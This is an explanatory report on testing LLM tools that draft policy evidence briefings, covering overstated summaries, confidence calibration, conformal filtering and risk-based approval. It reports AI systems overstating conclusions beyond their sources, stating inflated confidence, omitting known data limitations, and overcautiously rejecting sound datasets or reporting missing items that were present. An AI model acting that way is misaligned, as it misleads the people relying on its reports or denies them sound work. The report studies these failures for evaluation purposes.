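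Other studies also found that LLMs do better where the criteria are explicit. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on a checklist of what observational studies should report. The models agreed completely with human reviewers on standard formatting items, but less on complex questions of method. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appraised papers on microbes and cancer without inventing or distorting anything in 75 answers. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro left out more information than any other model tested, and leaving out a study's main limitation makes its evidence look stronger. The smaller GPT-5 Nano misread some of the methods, which affected its judgement of how strong the evidence was.

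Polzak and colleagues found that LLMs were less sceptical of weak studies than experts were. Their test questions were balanced across levels of certainty, so a shortage of questions about poor evidence can't explain this weakness.

These results support the briefing's caution but not its claim that the limit is inherent. The improvement from older models to GPT-5 suggests that at least some of the difficulty is temporary. Unpublished knowledge is a harder problem, because a tool can't retrieve what nobody has written down. Guyatt makes a more modest claim than the briefing, that AI cannot replace this judgement "at least not yet", and he wants the software to justify each key decision so that a person can check it. For the invented briefing, the tool could draft a judgement on each GRADE domain and quote the passages behind it, and a reviewer who knows the method could then decide on the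 rating.

### How summaries overstate findings

Even if nobody asks an LLM for a rating, its wording affects how certain the evidence seems. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways in which a conclusion can become broader:

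- *It loses its quantities and limits.* "Strips reduced nitrate in nine of the 12 trials" becomes "strips reduce nitrate".
- *It moves from the past to the present tense.* "Nitrate fell" becomes "nitrate falls", as if the result held everywhere and always.
- *It becomes advice.* "Nitrate fell in fields with strips" becomes "farmers should plant strips".

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts had a summary with at least one such broad conclusion. Twenty of the original abstracts already had one.

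| Model | Plain request | Asked to work step by step | Asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it, but they haven't tested this. With the temperature set to zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

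Experts who had summarised the same medical articles for a journal digest did not broaden the conclusions significantly. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the LLM summaries as in the experts' summaries, which means that broad conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common. For example, if 30 in 100 human summaries had a broad conclusion, about 68 in 100 LLM summaries would have one.

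The study measured whether summaries were faithful to the original, not whether they were true. A change to the present tense is sometimes justified, so not every case in the table would mislead a reader. The human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have done worse. But someone who asks for a summary usually expects the original conclusion, and the most common change was to drop quantities and limits.

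The problem persists in more recent models. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), LLMs rated scientific conclusions, including unqualified ones, higher than scientists or laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred unqualified statements for reporting science, whereas the human respondents disliked them.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the most direct test of current tools. The researchers had seven systems write research reports and extracted the main conclusions. For each conclusion, one LLM agent searched all the documents the report cited for supporting evidence, and another searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An LLM judge then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5. The researchers regard conclusions that score 3 or more as materially misleading. On one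 set of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended Claude because it stayed closest to the original texts. In the newer test, two Claude models overstated their evidence more often than two GPT models did. The earlier test involved summarising a single text and the newer one combining many, so a ministry should test a model on the kind of writing it needs rather than rely on a provider's earlier results.

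The tools probably overstate the evidence partly because they rarely open the documents they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. They worked mostly from search results, which may leave out a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave the models the full documents, instructions to match the strength of their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that still scored 3 or more.

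| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions helped here, although asking for accuracy had backfired in the earlier study. The wording may explain part of the difference, because telling a model to match its claims to the evidence is more specific than telling it to avoid inaccuracies. The percentages are rough, because a person who scored a sample of the same conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. But the same judge scored all four conditions, so the improvement is more reliable than the exact figures.

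Asking the tool to pick the better option also seemed to encourage overstatement. If the ministry asked whether strips or wetlands are the more promising way to reduce nitrate, the tool might drop qualifications to support its choice. Asking where and under what conditions each has worked would push the tool less toward choosing one.

### One sentence, three omissions

Suppose the invented briefing includes this careful sentence: "In nine comparisons of farms with and without planted strips, all on sandy soils, runoff from the farms with strips contained 40% less nitrate on average (range 5% to 70%)." Each version below leaves out one piece of information.

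| What is missing | The sentence in the briefing | What the minister might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The place | "In nine comparisons of farms with and without planted strips, runoff from the farms with strips contained 40% less nitrate on average (range 5% to 70%)." | Strips are worth paying for across the country, including on heavy clay with drainage pipes, which nobody studied |
| The study type | "On sandy soils, planted strips reduce nitrate in runoff by 40% on average (range 5% to 70%)." | Strips cause the whole difference, so making them compulsory would have the same effect. But farmers who chose to plant strips may also have used less fertiliser |
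| The range | "In nine comparisons of farms with and without planted strips, all on sandy soils, runoff from the farms with strips contained 40% less nitrate on average." | Any farm on sandy soil can count on a reduction of about 40%, so the ministry can set that as a target. Yet on one of the farms the difference was only 5% |

All three versions cite real studies and give the right average, so an analyst who checks only the reference and the number would approve all three. The ministry could require the tool to record the place, study type, number of studies and range for every main finding before it writes the sentence. If the tool can't fill in a field, the briefing should show that it is missing.

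## Measuring and reporting how often the tool is wrong

A briefing can describe the place, study type and range of a finding and still contain the tool's mistakes. Some tools attach a confidence figure to each claim, which would let the analyst in the invented case check the most doubtful of the 40 claims first. This helps only if the figures are calibrated, meaning they match how often the claims turn out to be right.

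### Scoring calibration

To measure calibration, people check a set of the tool's answers, and software sorts the answers into bins with similar stated confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |share right − average stated confidence|

Suppose the tool answers 200 test questions. It gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 55 are right.

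ECE = 100/200 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 100/200 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.10

On average, the tool's stated confidence differs from its accuracy by 10 percentage points. The ECE doesn't show the direction of the difference, but here the tool is overconfident in both bins.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a tool can reach a perfect ECE of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. In the example, all 200 answers would have a confidence of 65%, so the scores wouldn't help the analyst decide which to check first.

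Two other measures help to detect this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

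| Confidence stated for the two groups of answers | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.230 | 0.61 |
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 75% and 55% | 0 | 0.218 | 0.61 |

The last row shows the tool's figures corrected to match the test results. This removes the calibration error but leaves the AUC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. The uninformative 65% has a slightly better Brier score than the original figures, so a team should ask a vendor for the AUC as well.

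### Asking the model

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the LLM how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any model, but the figure isn't guaranteed to be accurate, because the model generates it as text, like the rest of the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that an LLM has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do.

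In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 LLMs on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on how hard the questions were. In one test, the models were given a person's sex and an age the person had reached. They had to guess the age at which the person would die and estimate the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. US life tables supplied the true probabilities. The models' average estimate for being within one year was 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. For being within 20 years, their average estimate was 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. If policy questions follow the same pattern, the models' stated confidence will be most inflated on the hardest questions, where an analyst most needs a warning.

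In the life-expectancy test, the stated confidence of models that reason before answering had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of about 0.19, and five models did worse. The two best scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access.

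ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. However, its Brier score was the same as the winner's to three decimal places, so this comparison shows little. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a better warning against judging calibration by a model's maker or release date. It is a recent model from the same company, and had the worst score in the study, 0.367.

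Models may contain better information about their own accuracy than the confidence they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside models, almost unrelated to the confidence they expressed. Using that signal requires access to a model's internal workings, which a ministry that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have. A ministry that runs a small model on its own computers would have access, but the confidence that model states may be even less informative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

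### Reading token probabilities

Software can also calculate an LLM's confidence in an answer from the probabilities the LLM computes for possible next tokens. For a multiple-choice question, the software divides the probability of each answer token ("A", "B", "C" or "D") by the sum of all four. For a short answer, it asks the LLM whether the proposed answer is true or false. If the LLM gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

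This method assumes that a token's probability reflects the chance that the answer is right, which isn't guaranteed. It also needs a provider that reveals the probabilities, and many don't. The method fails when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. As Michael and colleagues explain, once the model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" becomes very probable, however poor the reasoning was. Long answers are also hard to assess this way because the same finding can be worded in many ways. A low probability for one sentence about stream strips may only mean that the model could have phrased it differently.

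Comparisons of token probabilities with stated confidence have given mixed results. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated in GPT-4o and two Llama models, whereas *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. These results are compatible because the first concerns calibration and the second ranking. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that prompt wording strongly affects stated confidence and that no way of asking works best everywhere.

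### Comparing several answers

A tool can also answer the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. Software groups the answers by meaning, so that "about 40%" and "roughly two-fifths" count as the same, and then calculates the semantic entropy:

H = −(sum over all groups of p × ln p)

Here p is the share of answers in each group, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that in ten runs of the invented query, seven answers put the nitrate reduction at about 40%, two put it at about 10%, and one reports no effect.

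H = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.80

H would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. H is not a probability, so the team still has to use labelled examples to measure how often answers with a given entropy are right.

The method detects only errors that vary from run to run. If the tool misreads a passage the same way every time, the entropy is zero but the answer is still wrong. Ten runs also take about ten times as much computation as one, and the method usually requires another model to group the answers by meaning.

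### Removing claims until a target is met

Conformal methods are the only ones of the four that come with a mathematical guarantee. They delete the least certain claims from an answer until the rest meets a target error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this in five steps:

1. *Label examples.* The LLM answers a set of n questions and splits each answer into claims. People mark each claim as true or false.
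2. *Score the claims.* The LLM writes five more answers to each question. A claim scores higher the more of these answers contain it.
3. *Find the safe cut-off for each answer.* This is the lowest score at which every claim that remains is true.
4. *Choose one cut-off for all answers.* The team decides what share α of answers may contain an error and sorts the n safe cut-offs from lowest to highest. It then picks one with the same formula that Goo and colleagues use to flag citations.
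5. *Filter new answers.* The tool deletes every claim below the chosen cut-off and rewrites what is left.

With 49 labelled questions and a tolerance of 20%, the team would use the cut-off at position (49 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 40. Each new answer then has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claim. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the tool then has to delete more claims, and in the extreme case all of them.

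Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, labelling 50 answers by hand for each of three kinds of question. For short biographies, the method raised the share of answers with no false claim from about 25% to about 80%, but it had to delete around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points by deleting a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it raised the share by about the same amount by deleting only a tenth. A current model would probably make fewer errors and so lose fewer claims.

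Longer answers are more likely to contain an error, so a ministry that insisted on an error-free briefing would have to accept a very short one. If each of the 40 claims in the invented briefing had a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.99^40, or 67%. To raise this to 90%, each claim would need a 99.7% chance.

Deleting claims can also leave the rest of the answer misleading or unsupported. If the tool treats "the trials were on sandy soils" as a separate claim and gives it a low score, the filter removes a qualification that the minister needs. It may also remove a step that later claims depend on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining claims stay coherent. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) applies the target while the model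 generates the answer, which keeps more useful text than filtering afterwards.

### When the questions change

The conformal guarantee requires new questions to be *exchangeable* with the labelled ones, which roughly means that both come from the same source in no particular order. Any correction based on test results needs a similar assumption. Suppose the ministry tests its tool on questions about sandy soils and then asks about clay farms with drainage pipes. Fewer studies exist on such farms, so accuracy will probably fall, and the life-expectancy test suggests that stated confidence will fall by less. The analyst could not tell from the answer that the guarantee no longer applied.

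A guarantee can also hold on average but fail for one subject. Suppose 90% of the questions concern sandy soils, where 85% of answers are free of errors, and 10% concern clay, where 35% are. Overall, 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80% of answers are free of errors, as promised, but 65% of the answers about clay contain an error.

The ministry can protect itself by labelling questions of each kind and reporting the results for each kind separately. Small samples limit how finely it can divide the questions. If 75 of 100 answers are right, the true accuracy is probably between 66% and 82%, but if 15 of 20 are right, the range widens to about 53% to 89%.

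### Abstention and its cost

A tool can use its confidence to decide when to abstain. If the tool in the 200-question example answered only at 90% confidence, it would give 25 wrong answers instead of 70, but it would leave half of the questions unanswered, including 55 that it would have got right. A quarter of the answers it gave would still be wrong, compared with the tenth that its confidence suggests.

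The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of failure is. Suppose the ministry considers a wrong claim five times as bad as an unanswered question. The tool should then answer only if the chance of error is below 20%. Its stated confidence implies a 10% chance of error on the first 100 questions, so by that measure it should answer them. But even its most confident answers were wrong 25% of the time in the test, so it should abstain on all 200.

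Accuracy figures can leave out questions the tool did not answer. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 203 life-science tasks. On tasks that involved checking an analysis, Claude Fable 5 had the highest average of any model, 83.8 out of 100, but that average covered only 56.9% of those tasks. When the researchers filled the gaps with results from Claude Opus 5, the average fell to 79.1, below the 81.7 Opus 5 scored alone. They left Fable 5 out of the ranking for this reason.

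Researchers differ in how they count refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each one as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse the hardest questions. Michael and colleagues excluded 54 replies such as "maybe" and "I'm not sure" because they had no rule for scoring them. A refusal may not reflect doubt. In *ConfidenceBench*, most refusals to recall a word from a well-known text were about copyright.

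In AbstentionBench, an earlier test cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, extra training in reasoning could make models worse at declining unanswerable questions. Models can also be too cautious. The agents in *DISCERN* lost points for rejecting sound data, and IPCC Chat wrongly reported that a list was missing. A tool that abstains should therefore show what it searched, so that the analyst can continue from there.

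### Weather forecasts as a comparison

Weather forecasters can test their probabilities far more thoroughly, because they learn the outcome within days. On 1 July 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put an AI ensemble into daily use alongside its physics-based one. An ensemble is a set of slightly different forecasts, and the AI ensemble has 51 (ECMWF, 2025). If 36 of them predict a gale, its raw probability is 36/51, or about 71%.

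*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compares the two ensembles' wind forecasts with measurements from 9,246 weather stations over 153 days. This gives up to 1.4 million cases for each forecast horizon, while Mohri and Hashimoto had 50 labelled answers for each kind of question.

One way forecasters test calibration is to sort an ensemble's forecasts from lowest to highest and note where the measured wind falls among them. Over many days, it should fall equally often in every position. If it falls outside the range too often, the ensemble is overconfident. Forecasters also want *sharpness*, meaning a narrow range. Like the tool that states 65% for every answer, a forecast that gave the season's usual range every day could be well calibrated but useless for judging whether to expect a storm.

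The physics-based ensemble predicted wind substantially better than the AI one. When Kocsis and Baran corrected both using recent forecasts and the measurements that followed, both improved and the gap between them shrank, with most of the significant differences at short horizons. ECMWF has since upgraded its AI ensemble, so the comparison may be out of date. The AI system does better on many other variables. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based system's for most of them, although the AI system tends to underpredict the intensity of tropical cyclones.

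Rare events are harder to assess, even with this much data. AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, so record-breaking heat differs from their training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2026 that AI models predict record heat, cold and wind less well than physics-based models, according to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026). They tested single forecasts, whereas *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) tested ensembles. It found that the AI ensembles were well calibrated for extremes and missed far fewer heat records than the physics-based one. *Beyond the record* (2026) also disputes that AI generally fails to predict extremes beyond those in the past. The studies disagree partly because each team defined and scored extremes differently, and more observations can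 help settle the disagreement.

### Why policy forecasts rarely get a score

Suppose the invented briefing gives a 70% chance that compulsory strips will cut nitrate in streams by a quarter within five years. If the ministry doesn't make strips compulsory, nobody can check the forecast. If it does, the check takes five years, and a fall in nitrate might be due to dry weather or lower fertiliser use. Even a clear outcome would be little evidence about calibration, because a 70% forecast allows for either result.

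A handful of forecasts wouldn't show whether a tool is well calibrated either. If a well-calibrated tool made ten separate forecasts at 70%, there would still be a 15% chance that five or fewer came true. Policy forecasts also usually differ from one another more than daily wind forecasts do. Tretter (2025) writes in *Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts* that policy is hard to predict because societies are complex and constantly changing. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, a new variant or an unexpectedly effective vaccine could overturn a forecast.

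The ministry can still score parts of the tool's work. Experts can check whether the tool's claims match their sources, and the ministry can score its short-term forecasts, such as next month's nitrate level at 50 monitoring stations. Good results would be encouraging but would not show that the tool's five-year policy forecasts are calibrated.

### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

Readers may misjudge an answer even if the model is well calibrated. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 members of the US public and three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They could not see the model's confidence, which the researchers measured from its token probabilities.

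The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well (AUC 0.75 to 0.78), while the readers' estimates did little better than chance (0.59 to 0.60). Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They were also more confident in longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers might therefore trust a two-page briefing more than a two-line answer with the same error rate.

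The gap between readers and models narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence. But no participant used a tool that matched the two. Each saw a mixture of wordings, and the researchers afterwards kept only the estimates where the wording happened to fit. The result is promising, but it still needs to be tested with people using such a tool.

Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, choosing the model's answer 82% of the time. Matched wording did not make their answers more accurate. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge, so they had little basis for choosing a different answer when they doubted the model. A hydrologist who saw "not sure" beside a claim could open the field trial and check it, but the study didn't test this situation.

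Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite three earlier studies with similar findings. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, statements of uncertainty reduced over-reliance on an LLM. In another study by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while checkable sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. In the third study, marking uncertain words reduced over-reliance, but it often took readers more time and did not reliably help them judge when to rely on the model. Reducing over-reliance may also lead people to reject more right answers.

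### The illusion of certainty

Tretter argues that AI can give political leaders a false impression of absolute certainty. All forecasts are uncertain, but he says the uncertainty in AI forecasts often goes undisclosed or unnoticed because people regard the systems as highly reliable. His argument is conceptual, and he reports no experiment.

LLMs express more confidence than their accuracy justifies, and readers trust them more when they give longer answers. In *DISCERN*, agents also sometimes recognised a limitation in the data but left it out of their conclusions.

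However, the same evidence suggests that the illusion is avoidable. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study responded clearly to plain statements of doubt, and ECMWF's ensembles show that an AI system can present a range of outcomes as its normal output. The illusion seems to depend largely on how developers present the results, though none of these experiments tested ministers making decisions.

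A confidence figure that comes straight from the model can give readers false certainty. A more accurate note in the invented briefing would give the test result: "In a test on 200 questions about farm runoff, answers that the tool marked as 90% certain were right 75% of the time." The briefing should rate the certainty of the evidence separately and mention that the test included no questions about clay farms with drainage pipes.

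## Testing the tool with experts and deciding which tasks to give it

A tool may do well on one task and badly on another, even within a single field. In *DISCERN*, the life-science test by Huang and colleagues, the model GLM-5.3 scored 100 out of 100 for checking data on protein structure and 3.5 for verifying analyses of gene-editing experiments. Nobody could have predicted the second result from its overall score of 70.5. A ministry therefore has to approve each task separately instead of approving the tool as a whole. The procedure for each task has six steps.

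1. *State the intended use.* The team writes down what the tool will do, which documents it will work from, and who will use the result for what.
2. *Rate the risk.* This depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do and how much weight the output will carry beside other evidence.
3. *Fix the pass marks.* The team does this before it sees any results.
4. *Write the test questions with experts.* They know which mistakes matter and which ones look plausible.
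5. *Compare the tool with current practice.* Analysts answer the same questions without the tool.
6. *Decide.* The team permits the task, restricts it or refuses it.

### The FDA's framework for rating risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has proposed a formal version of this procedure for drug companies. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective and well made. It uses three terms that apply just as well to other fields:

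- *Context of use* is the specific role and scope of the model in answering a question, including whether people will use other evidence alongside it.
- *Model influence* is how much the model's output contributes compared with the other evidence.
- *Decision consequence* is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. The FDA recommends considering how likely that result is as well as how severe.

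Influence and consequence together determine the risk. The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical cases. In one, a company is testing a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. Earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours, and the company now wants to use a model to identify participants who can safely go home. The model would be the only basis for that decision, so its influence is high. Someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment, so the consequence and the overall risk are also high.

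In the other case, a model inspects images of vials to check that each contains the right volume of a drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from every batch. This makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium.

The check on the vials lowers the risk by reducing the model's influence. It does not change the consequence, which the FDA rates without regard to how anyone uses the model. The check works only because it is independent. In the invented stream-strip case, a second analyst could make an independent check by extracting the nitrate results from a sample of trials without seeing the tool's figures. Reading the tool's draft and finding it plausible would not be enough, because the draft may have shaped the analyst's view.

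The framework doesn't fit a ministry perfectly. The FDA excludes uses that only make work more efficient, such as drafting a submission, as long as they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A tool that drafts briefings also selects evidence and describes how strong it is, so it can change the decision and doesn't clearly fit this exclusion. The FDA also gives no numerical pass marks. It asks for stricter ones where the risk is higher, and leaves the rating to the judgement of specialists, companies and its own staff.

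The document is still a draft, according to FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, which lists publications up to January 2026, and Drug Discovery News, which describes it as "still pending finalization". Even a final version would not be legally binding. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency jointly published broader principles, which also call for a clear context of use and a risk-based approach. Adopting them is voluntary, according to Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026).

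The FDA is applying its existing manufacturing rules to AI. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) describes a warning letter the agency sent in April 2026 to a manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications and procedures. The FDA told the company that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output from an AI agent. According to the article, the letter does not specify how thorough the review must be, or whether a tool with good test results would need less review.

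### Writing the questions and setting the pass marks

Experts can write questions that test for mistakes an outsider would not think of. For example, some field trials report the weight of nitrate in water, while others report only the weight of the nitrogen in that nitrate, which is about 4.4 times smaller. A hydrologist would include both kinds of trial in a question to see whether the tool converts the figures before comparing them.

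*DISCERN* has traps of this sort. In one task, agents had to map a chemical mark that covers broad regions of the genome. The software they used looks for narrow peaks by default. With that setting, it runs without an error and returns a result that looks complete, but it breaks up the regions and underestimates their total size.

The test also needs cases where nothing is wrong. Huang and colleagues gave eight models eight sound datasets each, with the same instructions as for the faulty ones. The models accepted the data in only 19 of the 64 cases. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score, accepted one of its eight datasets, while Claude Opus 5 accepted five. A tool that flagged every trial of stream strips would catch all the faulty ones, but it would waste the analysts' time and might lead them to drop good evidence. The ministry should set one pass mark for finding faults and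 another for accepting sound studies.

Tests should also give separate marks for noticing a problem and for allowing for it in the conclusion. In 425 analyses in *DISCERN*, an agent earned full marks for recognising a problem, but in 126 of them (30%) it earned only half marks for how well its conclusions reflected the reliability of the analysis.

If the answers to the test questions are already public, an LLM may have learned them in training, so unpublished briefings and very recent trials are safer material. The team also needs to keep the questions it uses to adjust the prompts out of the final test, so that the tuning doesn't inflate the result. The FDA likewise separates the data for developing a model from the data for testing it.

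There is no standard pass mark for these tools. Even in evidence synthesis, where researchers have studied automation for years, they have not agreed on what level of performance is acceptable, as Thomas and Hair acknowledge in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. Comparing the tool with current practice is therefore especially useful. Analysts can answer the same questions without the tool, and experts can then grade all the answers without knowing the source of each.

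Suppose the analysts misreport a study in 6% of their answers and the tool does so in 4%. The tool would fail a pass mark of 2% but might still be an improvement, depending also on the kinds of error each makes. Typing slips by analysts would raise some figures and lower others, whereas a tool that always overstates the effect of the strips would mislead the minister in one direction.

The team should decide in advance which of these comparisons counts. After months of work on a tool, a team that set a limit of 2% and then measured 4% might be tempted to raise the limit to 5%. The FDA asks companies to write the plan first and to report any departure from it.

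### How many test questions are enough

A perfect result on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. If a tool fails on a share *p* of questions, and each failure is independent of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* questions is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a tool passes all 30 questions, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, so it could still be wrong almost one time in ten. For n questions, the limit is roughly 3/n, which gives 10% for 30 questions and 2% for 150.

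The table shows how many questions a team needs in order to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below a given level.

| Failures in the test | Below 10% | Below 5% | Below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 59 | 149 |
| One | 46 | 93 | 236 |
| Two | 61 | 124 | 313 |

Requiring zero failures can also reject good tools. A tool with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of answering 149 questions without a failure. If the team asks 313 questions and allows two failures, the chance rises to 39%. A tool will pass reliably only if its failure rate is well below the limit, or if the test is even larger and allows more failures.

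The 40 claims in the invented briefing are not 40 independent tests, because if the tool misread one field trial, every claim based on that trial may be wrong. The questions also have to resemble the real work, since 149 correct answers about sandy soils would be little evidence that the tool can answer questions about clay.

Testing takes experts' time, so it makes sense to test most thoroughly where the risk is highest. If grading one answer takes ten minutes, 149 answers take about 25 hours. That is reasonable for a tool that will extract the figures a minister relies on, but excessive for one that only suggests search terms.

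### A pilot for the UK Foreign Office

The K4DD (Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy) programme answers questions from the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office with rapid reviews of evidence. Avis and colleagues describe how ten of its researchers tried three AI tools on 19 outputs between October 2024 and April 2025. Fifteen were reviews based on six days of research. The others were an annotated bibliography, a short summary of new studies and two longer reports on emerging issues.

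The pilot tested three tools: a general chat assistant, a research assistant that searches academic papers, and software for systematic reviews. For each output, a researcher filled in a form about the tool. The team coded the comments on five criteria as positive, mixed or negative. The ten researchers also rated the tools from 1 to 5 in three polls, at the start, middle and end of the pilot.

| Criterion | Positive | Mixed | Negative | Average rating, first to last poll |
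|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (accuracy, completeness, clarity) | 22% | 50% | 28% | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| Validity (credible, based on reliable evidence) | 50% | 28% | 22% | 2.8 to 3.3 |
| Relevance to the question | 22% | 56% | 22% | 2.9 to 3.1 |
| Verifiability (sources can be checked) | 33% | 44% | 22% | 3.1 to 3.4 |
| Speed | 44% | 50% | 6% | 3.5 to 4.0 |

The percentages fit 18 coded outputs, not 19, so each output accounts for between five and six percentage points. Comparisons between the tools rest on even fewer outputs. The chat assistant got positive comments on quality for one of its eight outputs, and the research assistant for three of its nine. Across all five criteria, 30% of the comments on the chat assistant were negative, compared with 9% for the research assistant. The researchers used the systematic-review software for only one of the coded outputs.

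The team also charted each output by how usable and how useful the tool had been. It called the tools "ideal" for four of the 19 queries, "tolerable" (useful but hard to use) for one, "superficial" for 11 and "no use" for three. Researchers found them most helpful at the start of a project, for getting to know a topic and clarifying the question, and less helpful for judging the quality of sources or writing the review.

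Some of this is due to the pilot's rules. The team told researchers not to generate text for the reviews with AI, and for legal reasons it banned them from uploading documents. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the tools could have drafted a review, or extracted findings from papers the researchers had already chosen. K4DD's questions are also difficult. They are often about contested or little-studied subjects, and much of the evidence is outside academic journals.

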